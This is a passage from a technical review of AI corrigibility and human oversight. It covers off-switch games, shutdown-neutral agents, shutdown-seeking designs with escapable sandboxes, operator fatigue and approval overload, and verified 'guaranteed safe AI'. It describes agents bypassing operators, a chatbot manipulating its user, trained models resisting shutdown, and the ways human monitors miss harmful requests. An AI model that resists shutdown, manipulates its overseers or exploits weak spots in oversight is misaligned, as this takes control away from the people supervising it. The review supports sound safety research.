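This exceeds 4 only when e is below one third. If the operator errs more often than that, the drone does better by acting on its own.

The threshold also falls as the drone becomes more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.98, it defers only while e is below about 4%. If it is certain, any chance of error makes it bypass the operator. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about a robot that is too certain of what an irrational person wants. The result is least helpful when the drone is confident and wrong, which is when the operator most needs the switch.

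Another difficulty is that the agent must already be trying to optimise the person's utility, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. The paper's construction instead modifies any given goal so that the agent accepts shutdown, but the original goal must still lead the agent to keep people informed and make shutdown harmless.

The game also assumes that the person knows enough to judge the action. Garber and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side private information and find that even an agent that shares the person's objective may avoid oversight. In a small example, the drone's camera has a clear view on half of its flights. On half of the flights, independently of the camera's view, the operator sees a warning that a crew may be near. Flying on is worth −20 if the view is blocked and the warning is on, and 10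 otherwise. Stopping is worth 0.

If the drone always defers, an operator who sees the warning can't tell whether the drone's view is clear. Flying on would then be worth −5 on average, so the operator stops the drone, and always deferring averages 5 across all flights. If the drone instead flies on without asking when its view is clear and defers otherwise, the operator can infer that any request means a blocked view, and the average rises to 7.5. The drone then bypasses the operator on half its flights, even though both have the same goal and reason perfectly. If the operator received a trusted message describing what the camera sees, the drone could defer every time and still average 7.5.

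*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reports that Garber and colleagues found that telling the person more, or the agent less, can reduce the agent's incentive to wait, because the choice to wait itself conveys information.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that the problem also affects agents that do not maximise a number. Thorstad restates the theorem with six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it has no preference about button tampering in itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers its prospects without a press, and will cause the press if it prefers its prospects after one.

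Thornley's remedy is an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. The drone would rather inspect five tanks than four in a 20-minute flight, but would have no preference between any 20-minute flight and any 10-minute one. This is different from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever option came with a small bonus. Someone can have no preference between two careers, and still have none after the first offers slightly more pay. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this design, unlike the off-switch game, doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its objective.

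Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid worlds to behave this way. Their measure of neutrality is

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. A second measure, usefulness, compares the agent's results with the best possible for the length it chose. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

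Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality reduces performance. Suppose a drone can inspect two tanks in a normal flight and five if it extends the flight. A drone that always extends inspects five, while a neutral one extends half of its flights and averages 3.5, yet both have perfect usefulness scores. The performance gap can grow without limit. If extending a flight meant blocking a stop order, half of all flights would also be far too often, so the designer would need a separate reason for the drone to obey.

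Thorstad also questions the theorem's assumption about tampering. A dog may prefer to eat something it has found, yet still drop it when its owner asks. Likewise, an agent could generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The theorem does not rule out such an agent, but it does imply that the agent must care about more than the outcomes of its actions.

### Causal definitions of control

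Carey and Everitt give definitions by which to compare these proposals. In their model, the agent acts, the human then requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent acts again. H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 means that the agent and any agents it has created have shut down, and U is the value of the outcome to the human. Three properties make an agent shutdown instructable:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If a request comes, shutdown follows.
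- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping. The agent must behave so that this holds.
- **Caution:** E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Stopping the agent does no harm on average.

Because of the "do", the first condition also covers requests that the human would never make in practice. Without the "do", a drone that always talked the operator out of stopping it would count as obedient. The vigilance condition rules out that drone, unless the operator was right to be persuaded. The caution condition rules out a drone that hangs a heavy load over a crew so that nobody dares to switch it off.

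Together, the three properties guarantee that the expected value to the human is not negative. Caution makes the value of stopping at least zero. If continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is expected to be at least as good as stopping.

Non-obstruction is a test of whether the human would stay in control after a change of mind. It is defined for a set of possible changes in what the human wants and the resulting changes in behaviour. An agent is non-obstructive if, after each change in the set, its behaviour is still at least as good for the human as shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance.

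The argument for benefit still applies after such a change, because the human still notices when to stop the agent and the agent still obeys. Conversely, if the agent sometimes disobeys or lets vigilance lapse, one can construct a change of mind that makes the failure harmful enough that the agent is worse than no agent. The definitions therefore require probability 1, which no real operator can provide. Non-obstruction does not require caution, so the drone with the heavy load could still satisfy it.

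An agent can shut down exactly when that is best and still obstruct its user. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. Because it has worked out what the user really wants, it stops at the right times and produces good results, but the user has no control over them. If the user comes to want obedience above all, the chatbot's constant disobedience is worth −1 to the user, whereas switching it off would be worth 0.

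For the drone, non-conflicting synthesis keeps an intervention possible but doesn't require that the operator know when to intervene. These definitions add that requirement. Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that maximises any task subject to the three properties. However, vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility, and a designer who had a formula for that could maximise it directly. The definitions are therefore more useful as a standard for testing other methods than as a design method.

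### Ranked objectives

Nayebi avoids the need for a full account of human values by giving the agent five separate objectives, with weights that fix their order of priority:

1. Wait for approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that change what the agent could achieve later, which Nayebi uses as a measure of irreversibility.
5. Do the task.

Each weight must be large enough that success at lower objectives cannot make up for failure at a higher one. Suppose the task is worth between −20 and 20, and the five weights are 200, 150, 120, 100 and 1. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, each multiplied by 200, so acting scores 400 points lower. Lying, irreversible effects and the task can together change the total by at most 240 + 100 + 40 = 380 points, so the agent waits. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights the best policy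 in a single round always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. Much of this follows directly from rewarding the agent for waiting, but the design does remove the off-switch game's dependence on how often the operator errs.

A real agent would have to learn these objectives from data, so Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors. If m is the largest error in the learned total score and c is the shortfall from imperfect planning, then

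P(failure) ≤ C(c + 4m),

where failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or taking an irreversible step. C depends on the margins between the weights. If the mildest irreversible action scores −0.5 on the fourth objective, the weights above give C = 0.16. With perfect planning and a score that is never wrong by more than 0.1 points, the chance of failure is at most 6.4%. With errors of up to 2 points, the bound exceeds 100% and tells the designer nothing. Moreover, m is the worst error in any situation, so one badly misjudged case can spoil the guarantee.

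The theorem for many rounds is much harder to use than the single-round result, and less convincing. It discounts each later round by a factor γ and requires every margin to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. One of the margins is smaller than the smallest of those four weights, and therefore less than a quarter of B. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below one ninth, which means the agent hardly plans ahead. With γ this small, the error bound also becomes very large, because it includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round, which is above 7,000 after five rounds.

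Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible yet harmful, or beneficial without being corrigible. The proof that his design benefits people assumes vigilance and caution, and how vigilant people are has to be measured. An agent that waits for approval of every action will need a lot of their attention.

Nayebi also shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that does something forbidden if the program finishes and otherwise does nothing. A method for judging all agents could then be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. The result concerns arbitrary agents, such as one that an attacker has rewritten. It doesn't prevent designers from proving a particular agent safe, or from accepting only agents that come with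 a proof. Nayebi also argues that a randomised check is feasible if it covers only a fixed number of steps.

### The Oversight Game

Asking a human about everything is impractical, so *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when an agent should ask. Its method leaves a trained agent unchanged and adds a layer that chooses at each step whether to play (act alone) or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

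The main theorem covers games with a shared quantity, called a potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when that player alone changes behaviour. It also assumes that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under these conditions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting without asking in some state, the human does not lose. Giving both players the same reward is the simplest way to meet the conditions, but it makes the theorem trivial, because whatever helps one player helps the other equally.

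Overman and Bayati use such a shared reward in their experiments. In a grid world, the penalty is 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, asking and overseeing together raise the expected reward whenever the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. Lava blocked the trained agent's usual routes, and the "human" could only substitute a random action that avoided immediate danger. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the two players' intervention rates fell gradually from about 50% to 28%.

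The researchers then trained two language models on office and household tasks with unclear instructions. On 30 tasks held back for testing, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. A language model played the human, so these figures measure coordination between two programs, not the behaviour of a person who may be tired or busy.

A second theorem shows that, if any safe joint policy exists, one with the least oversight is stable, in the sense that neither player can reduce its own effort without losing safety. But an unsafe arrangement can also be stable. When the agent never asks and the human always trusts it, either player would incur a 0.1 penalty by switching alone to asking or overseeing, and the outcome would not change. Learning in these games is guaranteed to approach a stable arrangement, but not necessarily a safe one. Because the human has no override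 when the agent plays, the safety guarantee depends on the agent's willingness to ask. Overman and Bayati chose this design to study that willingness. A drone should keep a stop command that works even if its planner does not comply.

### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, drop the third criterion and suggest giving an agent the goal of being shut down. If the agent becomes able to escape human control, it will use that ability to switch itself off, so the goal acts as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities.

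*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, March 2026) describes a design with two nested sandboxes. The agent works inside the inner one, and a simple off button lies between the two. The agent's main goal is to press the button, and its second goal is to be helpful if it can't. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any dangerous ability can get out and reach the button. For example, the designers could set up a web page that triggers shutdown when anyone visits it. An agent that gained unrestricted web access, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages, would first use that ability to trigger shutdown.

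Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers following this plan would never create a dangerous agent, on four assumptions:

- Every dangerous level of ability lies above a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an agent between those two levels before building a stronger one.
- That agent immediately escapes and presses the button.
- Developers then stop building stronger agents.

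The proof is two lines long, and Conitzer presents it mainly to expose its assumptions. The last assumption may be the hardest to believe, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the sandbox and try again. People might also come to depend on an agent that works for years and then finds a way out of the sandbox.

Soares and colleagues objected that an agent that wants to be shut down may do harm to make people press the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson consider the problem less serious than it looks, but it matters a great deal for enforcing an operator's limits. A drone with this goal might fly into the loading bay because that would make the operator stop it. Conitzer's design is therefore better suited to containing an unexpectedly powerful system than to keeping an ordinary one within bounds.

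### A proved property and a written rule

Developers of language models mostly rely on written rules instead. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal describes in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

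The ranking resembles Nayebi's but comes without a proof. Nayebi's theorem bounds how often an agent can fail if its learned objectives are accurate to within a given error. The code sets out what Microsoft wants, but it doesn't imply that a model trained on it will comply. In experiments covered by Thorstad's review of the evidence, trained models sometimes resisted shutdown, although clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated the resistance.

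A written rule such as "accept shutdown" applies more widely than the theorems. It covers a model that is browsing the web or writing code, where nobody has a formula for the off switch or for an irreversible action. The theorems require an objective that the designer has written down or can measure to a known accuracy, and nobody can yet do that for a large language model. The rule can guide training and give testers something to check, but the operator of a drone that runs on such a model should still have a stop order that goes through the verified filter.

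## The human supervisor as an assumption in the proof

Suppose the designers of the inspection drone prove that it stops within three seconds of an order. To conclude that it won't hit a maintenance crew, they must also assume that the operator notices the crew, understands that the drone is heading for it, decides to stop the drone at least three seconds before a collision, and has the authority to give the order. No proof about the drone supports these assumptions about the operator.

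Small failure rates compound. If the operator notices 95% of the situations that need an order, understands 95% of those noticed, and decides in time in 90% of those understood, the order comes in time in only about 81% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9), however good the software is.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reduces the claims about people to four conditions. The overseer needs causal power (an action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge to choose it), self-control (the ability to decide on it and carry it out) and fitting intentions (wanting to avert the harm). A broken stop button removes causal power, while a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander removes self-control even if the button works.

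Formal work often leaves its assumptions about the supervisor unstated. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (2018) points out that a control design with no model of human decisions assumes a trained operator in perfect health who issues sensible commands. Some researchers have instead included the operator in the model, which at least lets others see the assumption and dispute it.

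### Alerting the operator in time

Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, start from a specification that no controller can satisfy alone, so that a person must sometimes take over. Their main example is a car that drives itself but may need its driver. They set four criteria:

- **Monitoring:** the system decides whether to alert the driver from what has happened so far, not from predictions.
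- **Minimal intervention:** it calls the driver only when necessary.
- **Prescience:** it alerts the driver at least T steps before any state in which it could fail, where T is the driver's response time.
- **Conditional correctness:** the automatic controller makes no error before the alert, or in the T − 1 steps after it.

Because the specification is unrealizable, the environment has a strategy that forces a failure. The algorithm represents this strategy as a graph and discards every state fewer than T steps from failure, since an alert there would come too late. It then finds the minimum-weight set of environment moves that cuts every remaining path from the start to a failure. If the environment never makes those moves, the specification is realizable, so the algorithm can synthesize an automatic controller under that assumption. A monitor alerts the driver as soon as one of these moves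 occurs.

The weight for cutting a move is usually pℓ/c, where ℓ is the number of steps to the nearest failure, c is the number of moves open to the environment and p is a penalty that the designer chooses. An early handover has a higher weight because it occupies the driver for longer. A harmful move has a lower weight if the environment has many other moves, because it is then less likely to happen.

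In the example, the car must keep another car in sight on a two-lane road, and a third car can pull up alongside and block the first car's view. With T = 1, the algorithm found three combinations of moves that should trigger an alert from the starting position, and the third car advances in all of them. The theorem requires every failure state to be at least T steps from the start. It would not cover a driver who needed two steps, because the third car can reach a blocking position in one.

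The designer chooses T, and the theorem's guarantee is only as reliable as that choice. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds from a 1982 source on reactions to events on the road. With half-second steps, T would be between 2 and 5. But someone who has been reading while the car drove itself must first work out what is happening, so a T based on reaction times is probably too small.

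Li and colleagues allow the driver to respond to the road in any way, so their guarantee also does not cover what happens after the handover, or if the driver never takes the wheel.

A drone can often avoid this problem because it can stop safely if the operator doesn't answer. Suppose it approaches the loading bay at 10 metres per second, needs 10 metres to stop, and asks for clearance on the way. To avoid slowing down, it must ask 50 metres out if the operator takes four seconds to answer, and 110 metres out if the operator takes ten. If it still has no answer 10 metres from the bay, it brakes, so a slow operator delays the drone but doesn't cause it to break the limit. Designers should look for a safe default like this before they try to estimate T.

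*Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a car plan ahead to find situations it can't handle, so that it can warn the driver sooner or choose a route that needs no handover. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (2015) instead computes advice that keeps the system safe while restricting the person as little as possible. It doesn't address how to present the advice, and the safety guarantee depends on the person following it.

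### Operators who get tired

An operator's reliability can change within hours. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) includes this variation in the synthesis problem. In its example, a surveillance drone flies between six waypoints while an operator steers its camera. If an image is poor, the drone circles and the operator tries again.

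The operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. In one version, the operator gets a good image 90% of the time under low workload and 80% under high. After 10 tasks, fatigue multiplies both rates by 0.7. The average success rate falls from 85% to about 60%, and the number of attempts per good image rises from about 1.2 to 1.7. The synthesis program accounts for this drop when it searches for the best route.

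The figures are invented, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, but they follow trends in research on human performance. In one study they cite, the response rate of people watching for infrequent signals began to fall after as little as three minutes and eventually levelled off at 70–80% of its initial level. A proof that assumes a constant response rate could therefore be wrong within minutes of the start of a shift.

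Fitting the plan to a particular operator may lead the synthesis program to exploit that operator's weaknesses. In one mission, the operator chooses the next road at some waypoints, and the program minimizes fuel use. With a cautious operator who always avoids the restricted zones, the best route uses 8 units of fuel. With an operator who tends to enter the zones, perhaps for lack of training, the best route uses only 5 units because it can cut through one. If a restricted zone is a limit set by the supervisor, the designer has to state it as a separate requirement.

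Feng and colleagues also study a version with no probabilities for the operator's choices. The drone must then succeed whatever the operator does, and it can't be guaranteed to finish because the operator could send it around the same three waypoints forever. They fix this by assuming that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone with some fixed probability. The guarantee still depends on an assumption about a person, but it is a weaker one, and training records could supply the probability.

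The system can also be designed to tolerate some mistakes. Bloem and colleagues, who advise scepticism about any assumption concerning a human operator, describe a method by Ehlers and Topcu called k-resilience. The system keeps its guarantees as long as the assumptions are violated at most k times between trouble-free periods long enough for it to recover. A drone might tolerate one missed alarm if the operator answers the next few. This is more realistic than assuming that the operator answers every alarm, but it helps least when missed alarms come in clusters, as they tend to when the operator is tired or overloaded.

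### Learning a model of the human

A controller that must succeed against every possible human often has no winning strategy, so *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) restricts the game to behaviour learned from a simulated driver. The driver is built in ACT-R, a program that imitates human perception, memory and decision-making in 50-millisecond cycles. It follows another car and chooses an acceleration according to the time headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed.

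A learning algorithm presents sequences of headways, sorted into four levels, and records the driver's responses. From these it builds a finite-state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions (one for each state and level) that responds as the driver does. The synthesis program treats this machine as an opponent and searches for a controller that prevents the driver from ever overtaking the car in front. The controller accepts the driver's choice when there is no hazard, gives a hint when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high.

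The resulting guarantee applies to drivers who behave like the machine. But the machine only approximates the simulated driver, and the simulated driver only approximates people. The machine is also deterministic, so it always responds the same way to the same sequence of headways, unlike a real driver. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose running each controller against the full simulation and adding to the model any behaviour that defeats the controller, but they did not do this in their case study. They also warn that existing synthesis methods assume the controller can observe a person's mental state, when real systems can only infer it from weak signs such as gaze.

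This controller overrides the driver, and Li and colleagues consider that unsafe because the automation's model of the road may be wrong. The F-16's collision-avoidance system suggests that an override can be justified if the automation's model is narrow and well tested and the person may be unconscious, but traffic is much harder to model than the terrain that system avoids.

### More requests than one person can read

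Operators of software agents have a different problem, which is that the agents keep asking them things. Suppose the site manager supervises 12 agents, each of which makes 10 requests an hour, and reading a request properly takes 45 seconds. The manager needs

12 × 10 × 45 = 5,400 seconds,

or 90 minutes of attention in every hour. Even by doing nothing else, the manager can read only 80 of the 120 requests.

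The theorem "if the manager reads every request and refuses every harmful one, no harmful action runs" gives no assurance about this site, because its assumption is false in every hour of the working day. If the manager approves the other 40 requests unread, and harmful requests are as likely as any others to be among them, a third of the harmful ones get through.

Some requests have to wait even before there are enough to fill the supervisor's hour, because they don't arrive at even intervals. The next table assumes that they arrive at random and that each takes exactly 45 seconds to read.

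| Agents | Reading per hour | Average wait before reading starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5 minutes | 38 seconds |
| 6 | 45 minutes | 68 seconds |
| 7 | 52.5 minutes | 158 seconds |
| 8 | 60 minutes | grows without limit |
| 12 | 90 minutes | grows by about 30 minutes every hour |

A designer can repair part of the theorem by treating every unanswered request as a refusal. The manager's silence is then safe, as it was for the drone outside the loading bay. But a third of the agents' requests would be refused this way, and the manager could clear the queue by spending 30 seconds on each request instead of 45. Software can require a click, but it can't verify that anyone read the request first.

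Reducing the load is better. If a solver can show that 100 of the 120 requests fall within an outer limit the manager has already approved, the manager can handle the other 20 in 15 minutes. The designer can also cap the agents at a combined total of, say, 50 requests an hour. A monitor can enforce this cap as a safety property, so part of the proof's assumption about the manager becomes a guarantee about the agents.

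### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

These calculations treat the manager's attention as constant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents uses up that attention. People who use an agent have their own task to do and must also judge each of the agent's steps, often from more text than they can read. After approving many prompts in a row, they stop looking closely, which researchers call approval fatigue.

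In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower effect, an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case that needs a person. Minimal intervention, the second of Li and colleagues' criteria, makes this worse, because a controller that calls its operator twice a year satisfies the criterion very well but leaves the operator badly out of practice.

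Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that can arise when developers treat people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well and train it accordingly. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training produces more such summaries, even if nobody intends it, and these make careful review still less likely.

Experiments that long predate AI agents support the claim that vigilance declines during monotonous work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers using coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their evidence for lasting harm to people's abilities includes self-reports and a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a language model, a task quite different from supervising an agent. The case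 for fatigue during a shift therefore seems considerably stronger than the case that overseeing agents permanently erodes judgement, though a proof that assumes careful reading fails in either case.

### Better interfaces, machine help and sampling

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent needs a person to follow a plan while it is running. They also reject the hope that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on the ratings of tired people could reward the wrong behaviour.

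They partly accept a third reply, that the problem is one of poor tools. Better explanations and logs help, but people seldom study them in detail, and a wrong explanation can anchor the reader's judgement. No interface fixes a shift that is too long either. Their own proposals combine tools with changes at work:

- Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and submits it for review as a whole.
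- Software checks whatever requires no judgement.
- Employers schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the task without AI.
- The person who approves an action is not someone who benefits from it.

Some evidence suggests that machine assistance can work. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program offers a person a short list of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. On certain tasks, people who chose from the list were more accurate overall. These were classification tasks, where somebody knows the right answer and can calibrate the list, so the result may not carry over to an agent's request for a new permission.

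Sampling also detects repeated faults more reliably than isolated ones. If an auditor examines a random 10% of an agent's actions, they have a 10% chance of catching a fault that occurs once and an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching one that occurs 20 times. Sampling is therefore a poor way to prevent a single irreversible mistake.

Employers can measure how often overseers catch errors by planting known ones, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. This replaces an assumed detection rate with an observed one, but it takes many trials. An operator who catches all of 60 planted errors could still have a long-run miss rate of nearly 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 catches in a row. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and employers could misuse this form of workplace surveillance.

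Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough. Their paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, presents a framework from a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, with three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. In a handover, the person takes over when the system reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person intervenes in the right cases and trusts the system in the others, ideally so that the two together do better than either alone. A theorem that assumes the manager refuses every harmful request and approves every good one assumes perfect synergy.

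The framework also divides oversight among several people. Someone corrects individual outputs as they appear, developers look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. For the site manager's agents, other people would handle most of the sampling and all of the canaries. This relieves the manager, who has the least time, but only real-time oversight can stop an action before it does harm.

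### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. They must also be able to intervene, including with a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The drone's designer would have to decide what counts as a safe state, the same question that arose with the walkway.

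These provisions cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but they are weaker on workload. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules expect at each decision. A company could give the site manager every function on the list and still send, each hour, requests that take 90 minutes to handle.

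The requirement does not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the deadline for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and left the human-oversight duties unchanged. These uses include the administration of justice and access to education. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give the other new deadline, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

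The inspection drone might be in the product category if its software is a safety component. The agent that writes the drone's reports is probably in neither category, since most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because companies deploy them to work largely without people.

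## Whether the guarantee can extend to general-purpose AI

The inspection drone does one job in one yard, so its designers can write down most of what matters to its safety. A general-purpose AI system might write software for one user and give medical advice to the next, and nobody can list in advance everything its answers might affect. Some researchers still want such systems to carry the same kind of guarantee as the drone, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out what that would take in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

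### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, and produces either a proof that the specification holds in the world model or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. For the drone, the world model would supply φ and the specification would be ψ.

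The world model is necessary because people mostly care about outcomes, not outputs. A program can check each output against a list of known pathogens' DNA sequences to ensure that an AI never prints one of them. But ensuring that it never prints a sequence that could make people ill requires a model of how molecules cause disease.

The AI can remain a black box, like the drone's route planner behind its shield, as long as the verifier approves every output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a specification that the AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to pursue more. The robot vacuum cleaner's instruction, "Clean up as much dirt as possible", would not meet this requirement.

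"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each part of its framework by how much safety it would give. World models range from none, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have audited or that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of physics. Verifiers have 11 levels, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for a person to read, and only the top three give strong guarantees. The lowest of those three is a search that can show how much of the system's state space it hasn't covered.

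Researchers seek such guarantees because tests can miss serious faults. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

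One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. It falls somewhere between the drone and a general-purpose assistant in difficulty:

| | Inspection drone | DNA screener | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | motion, wind, sensor error | how molecular structure relates to disease | how people and institutions respond to its answers |
| Specification | stay out of the no-go areas | reject sequences above a set level of risk | do no harm |
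| Main difficulty | measuring wind, sensors and operators | gaps in biology | modelling people and defining harm |

### The claim that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling powerful AI. Under their plan, powerful hardware would run only code that carries a proof that it meets a specification. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, which developers would then convert into ordinary software because the inner workings of trained networks seem too messy to verify. People would decide on the specifications, with help from AI.

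The plan also covers changes to the limits. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a rule before a device acts. A "provable meta-contract" constrains how anyone may change that rule, for example by requiring a vote. People would still have to decide which supervisor has authority over a limit, but the hardware would then enforce their decision.

Tegmark and Omohundro base the "only path" claim on Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, any statement that holds in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way.

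This is correct for a computer on its own. If no reachable state breaks the rule, a list of all the reachable states amounts to a proof, though it may be too long for anyone to write out, since a single megabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 million possible states. The more serious gap is that the theorem applies to a formal description of the computer and its surroundings. A proof excludes every violation that the description can express, and a hostile AI would look for one that the description leaves out. The argument is a good reason to distrust a system that has no proof, but it doesn't show that a system with a proof is safe.

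### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme along these lines with £59 million. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show AI doing economically useful work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme has since dropped two large parts of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this strand into tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that it later cancelled the second phase of applications to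 physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. These demonstrations were meant to offer a safer alternative to open access, but ARIA says AI progress had already disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director. Her revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by giving fleets of AI agents the tools to produce verified software, hardware designs and control systems. It is due to end in late 2027.

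Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because it has a precedent. In HACMS, an American military research programme, expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, and the formally verified components withstood them. But the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI to change that.

The results ARIA has highlighted so far are preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical work on certifying AI agents. It also lists a project led by Radu Calinescu, whose DeepDECS method accounts for perception errors, to develop a framework for modelling and synthesis under uncertainty. The programme cancelled the phase that was meant to show AI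 running physical systems under quantitative guarantees. ARIA attributes this change of plan to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the mathematics.

### What undecidability rules out

Some arguments against verified AI start from Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property, meaning a property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this theorem to advanced AI.

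Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give an informal version of the proof:

1. Suppose a verifier could examine any AI's code and always determine correctly whether a "judge" program would accept all of that AI's outputs.
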